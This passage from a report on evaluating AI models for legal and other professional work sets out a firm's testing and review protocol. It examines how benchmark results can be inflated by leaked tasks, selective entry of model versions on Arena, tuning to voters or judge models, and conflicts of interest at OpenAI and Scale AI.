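2. **List the disqualifying errors before looking at any results.** For lease advice, these might include a wrong notice date, an invented or misdescribed case, law from the wrong jurisdiction, and leaving out a condition that could cost the client its right to leave. Estimate what each error would cost if nobody caught it. The list should cover omissions explicitly, since reviewers are likely to miss them.

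3. **Run every task at least three times.** Use the same model version, instructions, tools and effort setting that staff will use. Record how many tasks are free of disqualifying errors in all three runs, as well as the average.

4. **Check for disqualifying errors.** Someone who knows the field should check all 180 memos against the list and the source documents. They should also check the 60 memos that the firm's lawyers wrote, without being told which are which. This gives an error rate for both the model and the lawyers.

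5. **Compare the work blind.** Two lawyers should independently compare one AI memo per task with the firm's own and record a win, a tie or a loss. With 60 tasks, the win rate will have a standard error of about five percentage points. A memo with a disqualifying error fails even if both lawyers prefer it.

6. **Test the reviewers.** Plant about 40 errors in memos that lawyers review as part of their normal work, and remove them before anything goes to a client. If the reviewers catch 36, the true catch rate is probably between 76% and 97%. The lawyers should know that such tests take place, but not which memos contain the errors.

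7. **Set the review rule.** Put the firm's own figures into the formula for the saving per task, using the lower end of the range for the catch rate. If the expected losses exceed the saving, the firm shouldn't use the model for this work. If they don't, a lawyer should still check every memo against the list and the source documents before it goes out. For the most expensive errors, a second lawyer should check the relevant point without seeing the first one's conclusion.

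A 60-task test can show that a model is too dangerous to use, but it can't show that review is unnecessary. Even if no task produces a disqualifying error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5%, because the upper limit after n clean results is about 3/n. The three runs of each task don't count as separate results because they share the same request and documents.

Suppose review costs $86 per memo and an undetected error costs $100,000. If review catches every such error, dropping it saves money only when fewer than 0.086% of memos contain one. To confirm a rate that low, a firm would need about 3,500 memos in a row without such an error. Most firms will never have that much evidence for one kind of work, so they should keep reviewing every memo.

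The evidence also applies only to the version the firm tested. When the developer replaces the model, or the firm changes the model's instructions or tools, the firm should repeat the test on new tasks and restart its count of clean memos from zero.

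## Protecting the results from leaks, selective entry and conflicts of interest

A firm that tests a model on its own recent files knows who chose the tasks and how many attempts the model had. Readers of a published ranking have to trust other people about both, and those people may have a financial interest in the result.

### Public and private tasks

Anyone can download the 220 tasks in GDPval's gold subset, so a developer that wants a higher score could pay professionals to do them all and train a model on their work. At OpenAI's estimate of $398 per task, this would cost about $88,000, which is very little for a company that trains leading models.

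Scale AI launched the SEAL leaderboards with private prompts, but testing a model usually reveals the prompts to its developer. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can find the prompts in its logs and use them to train its next model. Scale AI was therefore too optimistic when it said at launch that nobody could game the leaderboards.

Scale AI addresses this problem with a first-time rule. By default, a model can join a leaderboard only if none of its developer's models has answered that leaderboard's prompts before. If Scale AI tests a developer's model in May, the model's successor can't join the same leaderboard in August unless Scale AI has written new prompts. The company planned to refresh the prompts several times a year.

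Scale AI may make an exception to this rule for a major launch. It can include a model whose developer could have seen the prompts if it thinks the developer is unlikely to have tuned the model to them. It then shows the model in grey, with a note about the risk. Some exception is reasonable, because a leaderboard without the newest models would be of little use. But a developer also gains most from a high score at a major launch, and Scale AI alone decides how big the risk is.

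Scale Labs still stated the rule in October 2026, although its leaderboards now use both private and open datasets. The rule can't protect PRBench, because Akyürek and colleagues published its tasks and marking criteria, and developers can train on both. Scale Labs doesn't seem to apply the rule to PRBench anyway, since its *PRBench Legal* leaderboard ranks 19 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can't assume that a SEAL leaderboard uses private tasks without checking.

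Artificial Analysis has steadily increased the share of private tests in its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it doubled the share from 20% to 40%. It then added 657 private business workflows from the software company Zapier, which raised the share to 45%, and by October it was 60%. These figures include tests that keep only the answers private.

GDPval-AA is also vulnerable to leaks because models can search the web while they work on its public tasks. Artificial Analysis displays models' deliverables for some of these tasks, so an agent could find another model's finished work. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis cuts off internet access, but it gives each new model the same 91 private tasks, so developers may have them in their logs, as with SEAL. An evaluator can ask developers to delete the prompts but can rarely confirm that they did.

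OpenAI could check whether training on GDPval's public tasks has inflated a model's score, because it has kept the other 1,100 tasks private. A model trained on the public tasks should do better on them than on the private ones. The public tasks might also be easier, so OpenAI should make the same comparison for a model that predates their release. Even with one expert verdict per private task, a gap of six points or more would be hard to attribute to chance.

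### Entering many models and publishing the best

A developer can also gain by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million votes on 243 models. Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and didn't publish the scores of those that never came out. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

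Extra entries give a developer extra chances at a lucky rating. If the versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of s, the best rating will be too high on average by

c × s

where c is about 1.5 for ten versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. After 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, s is about 10 points. The best of 27 equal versions would then look about 20 points better than it is.

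If the versions really differ, the developer can also pick the one that voters like best. The resulting gain reflects a real preference among voters, but a rival with only one entry doesn't get the same choice.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with models from the AI company Cohere. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The uncertainty intervals overlap in both pairs, so the experiment shows that a second entry can move a model up several places, but not how much developers usually gain. The paper's simulation doesn't settle this either, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

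Entering more models also gives a developer more data on what users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% in total. When they entered three versions of their own instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The critics also had a conflict of interest. Their paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and that Cohere's models compete on Arena.

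### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena replied that its published policy had covered private testing since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It said large companies entered more models because they made more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains a developer about 11 points, and said this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

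That estimate is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, s is about 6 points, and the formula above gives a gain of about 14. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair if the aim is to please Arena's voters, but a law firm or hospital needs other qualities, and the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for them.

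New votes also remove the part of a model's score that came from luck only gradually if the old votes still count. With 3,000 votes before a model's release and 2,000 after it, three-fifths of that error remains. Leaving out the earlier votes would remove it at once.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy from April 2026, shows which of the paper's recommendations it has adopted.

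| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees the score of an unreleased model, and it can withdraw the model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Choose models for votes fairly | New and leading models may appear more often, but Arena reweights the votes |
| List every retired model | Adopted |
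| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |

If Arena tested a model before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. The rules now deal fairly well with lucky scores, but developers with many versions can still test more of them and collect more data.

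Developers can also report selectively when they run tests of professional work themselves. A company could try several agent harnesses and effort settings on GDPval's public tasks and announce only the best result, so a buyer should ask how many setups the developer tried. An independent evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the setup in advance and publishing every run.

### Training towards the judge

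Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest example of a model tuned for voters. It reached second place on Arena in April 2025, but many users found it disappointing. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

To test how much Arena data can help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same number of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% of them from Arena. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions whose answers an AI judges, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The models improved little on other tasks.

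Arena objected that no people voted in this experiment. Models' scores on ArenaHard normally track their Arena ratings very closely, but that may not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. The experiment is good evidence that developers can raise a score on one test without making a model much better in general, but it doesn't show how far such a model would climb on Arena.

To guard against such tuning on SEAL Showdown, Gu promised that Scale AI would never sell or share data like the live leaderboard's that was less than 60 days old. The company can still sell older votes, and developers could use them to train a model to win, because voters' preference for long answers probably won't change much in two months.

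A developer could tune a model for GDPval-AA without any leaked data, because the tasks are public, Stirrup is open-source, and developers can get access to the judge models. They could build a close copy of the test and train a model on its verdicts. PRBench is just as exposed, since its rubrics are public and developers know that o4-mini marks the answers. Such tuning might make answers more complete but less accurate, as training on rubrics did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

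OpenAI used custom skills in its GDPval test runs, so it has adapted its software to the benchmark, though not necessarily its models. This is legitimate if customers get the same skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks much lower on AA-Briefcase than on GDPval-AA, which could be a sign of tuning to GDPval or a result of AA-Briefcase's messier files. An evaluator could test this by writing new tasks in GDPval's style, with equally complete briefings, and checking whether Kimi does worse on them than on the originals.

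### OpenAI's double role

OpenAI designed GDPval, hired the people who wrote and graded the tasks, and ran the models, including its competitors'. It also sells some of the ranked models. However, its first report put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first, more than eight points ahead of GPT-5, a result that a company trying to rig the test would be very unlikely to publish.

The first report is less useful for judging the later scores. In OpenAI's April 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the company didn't name the graders. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI more than they did with the first report, though this isn't evidence of bias.

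Having an outside company run the same tasks is a much better safeguard. Artificial Analysis could do this only because OpenAI had published the tasks. In Artificial Analysis's ranking from late November 2026, none of the top 15 entries is an OpenAI model, so OpenAI's choice of tasks doesn't guarantee its models a lead, at least with these judges.

### Scale AI, Meta and the Muse models

Scale AI sells data to the developers whose models it ranks. Its customers have included Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of the company. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes the shares as non-voting, so they don't give Meta formal control. OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale AI before the deal, and Reuters reported afterwards that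 Google planned to leave too.

Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, reports that Meta is still a Scale AI customer and that Alexandr Wang is both Scale AI's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. Scale AI may come to depend less on AI developers, as Dina (2026) writes in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that its applications business should overtake its data business within 18 months. But in *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), Scale AI says it is also deepening its work with leading AI labs.

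In October 2026, Meta's Muse models held the top three places on both PRBench leaderboards.

| Place | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Spark 1.3, 61.56 | Muse Spark 1.3, 59.54 |
| 2 | Muse Spark Open, 59.76 | Muse Wonder 1.0, 58.67 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder 1.0, 58.40 | Muse Spark 1.1, 55.01 |

This pattern alone doesn't show that Scale AI favoured its part-owner. Of the 19 leaderboards Scale Labs showed that month, Muse models led five and other companies' models led at least 12. No Muse model was in the top three on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.1 is third in a later version of the legal ranking. Scale AI also has a commercial reason to be fair, since it could lose other developers' business if they thought it rigged the scores.

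Muse models also do well on legal work when another company runs the test. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* uses 120 private tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1%, and Muse models came second, third and fourth with 23.3% to 25.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.2% and GPT-6 Astra 7.1%. This makes it more likely that Muse models are simply good at meeting detailed legal criteria.

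Still, Meta could have an advantage on PRBench without anyone changing a score. It might have trained its models on the public questions, as any developer could. It might also have bought training data from Scale AI that resembles PRBench, perhaps written by some of the same experts. The ranking would then overstate how well Meta's Muse models handle new questions.

#### An audit that would settle it

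An auditor without ties to either company would need to check four things:

1. **The marking.** The auditor should mark the answers again with o4-mini and other judges. If the scores change a lot, either Scale AI made mistakes or o4-mini has an unusual preference for Muse's answers.
2. **The quality of the answers.** Lawyers and finance professionals should compare Muse's answers with its rivals', without labels. This would show whether Muse's answers are better or only cover more of the checklist.
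3. **New questions.** Other experts should write about 400 questions and rubrics and keep them secret until the test is over. If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 points from question to question, this would measure the average gap with a standard error of one point. Muse Spark 1.3 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.4 points on the later legal ranking, so the test could show whether a lead of that size holds up.
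4. **The records.** Scale AI should disclose how often it ran each model, at which settings, and what related data it sold to Meta.

If Muse's lead disappeared on the new questions, only the records could show whether Scale AI's data had helped. The settings are worth checking because Scale Labs ran Muse Spark 1.3 at a higher effort setting than Claude Fable 5.2. But it ran Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same high setting as Muse, so it didn't disadvantage all of Meta's rivals.

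Scale AI said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted outside organisations review its leaderboards. Scale Labs' October page doesn't name any reviewer.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can carry out much of this audit because PRBench is public. With SEAL's original private prompts, readers see only the scores and can't check for ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 impossible criteria from its private legal tasks and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Since one missed criterion fails a task, those 17 could have made up to 14% of the test impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the grading software hid tracked changes in Word documents from the judges. It could fix this because Harvey had published the software.

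A lawyer can read GDPval's public legal tasks and decide whether they resemble their firm's work. With a private test, the lawyer has to rely on the evaluator's description. This is a serious drawback for a buyer, because a high score on unsuitable tasks is useless even if nobody has cheated.

The best arrangement is to publish some of the tasks and keep the rest private. GDPval is already divided this way, but its first results came from the public part. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase alongside the private test. Evaluators should report scores on both parts, since a large difference can be a warning sign. They should also let outside experts read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find. When new tasks replace old ones, evaluators can release the old set for anyone to check.

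A firm can protect its own tests in a similar way. It should send tasks to a developer only under a contract that forbids keeping them or training on them. It should also write new tasks before it next chooses a model. The supplier shouldn't select the tasks, and the person who proposed the purchase shouldn't grade the results.
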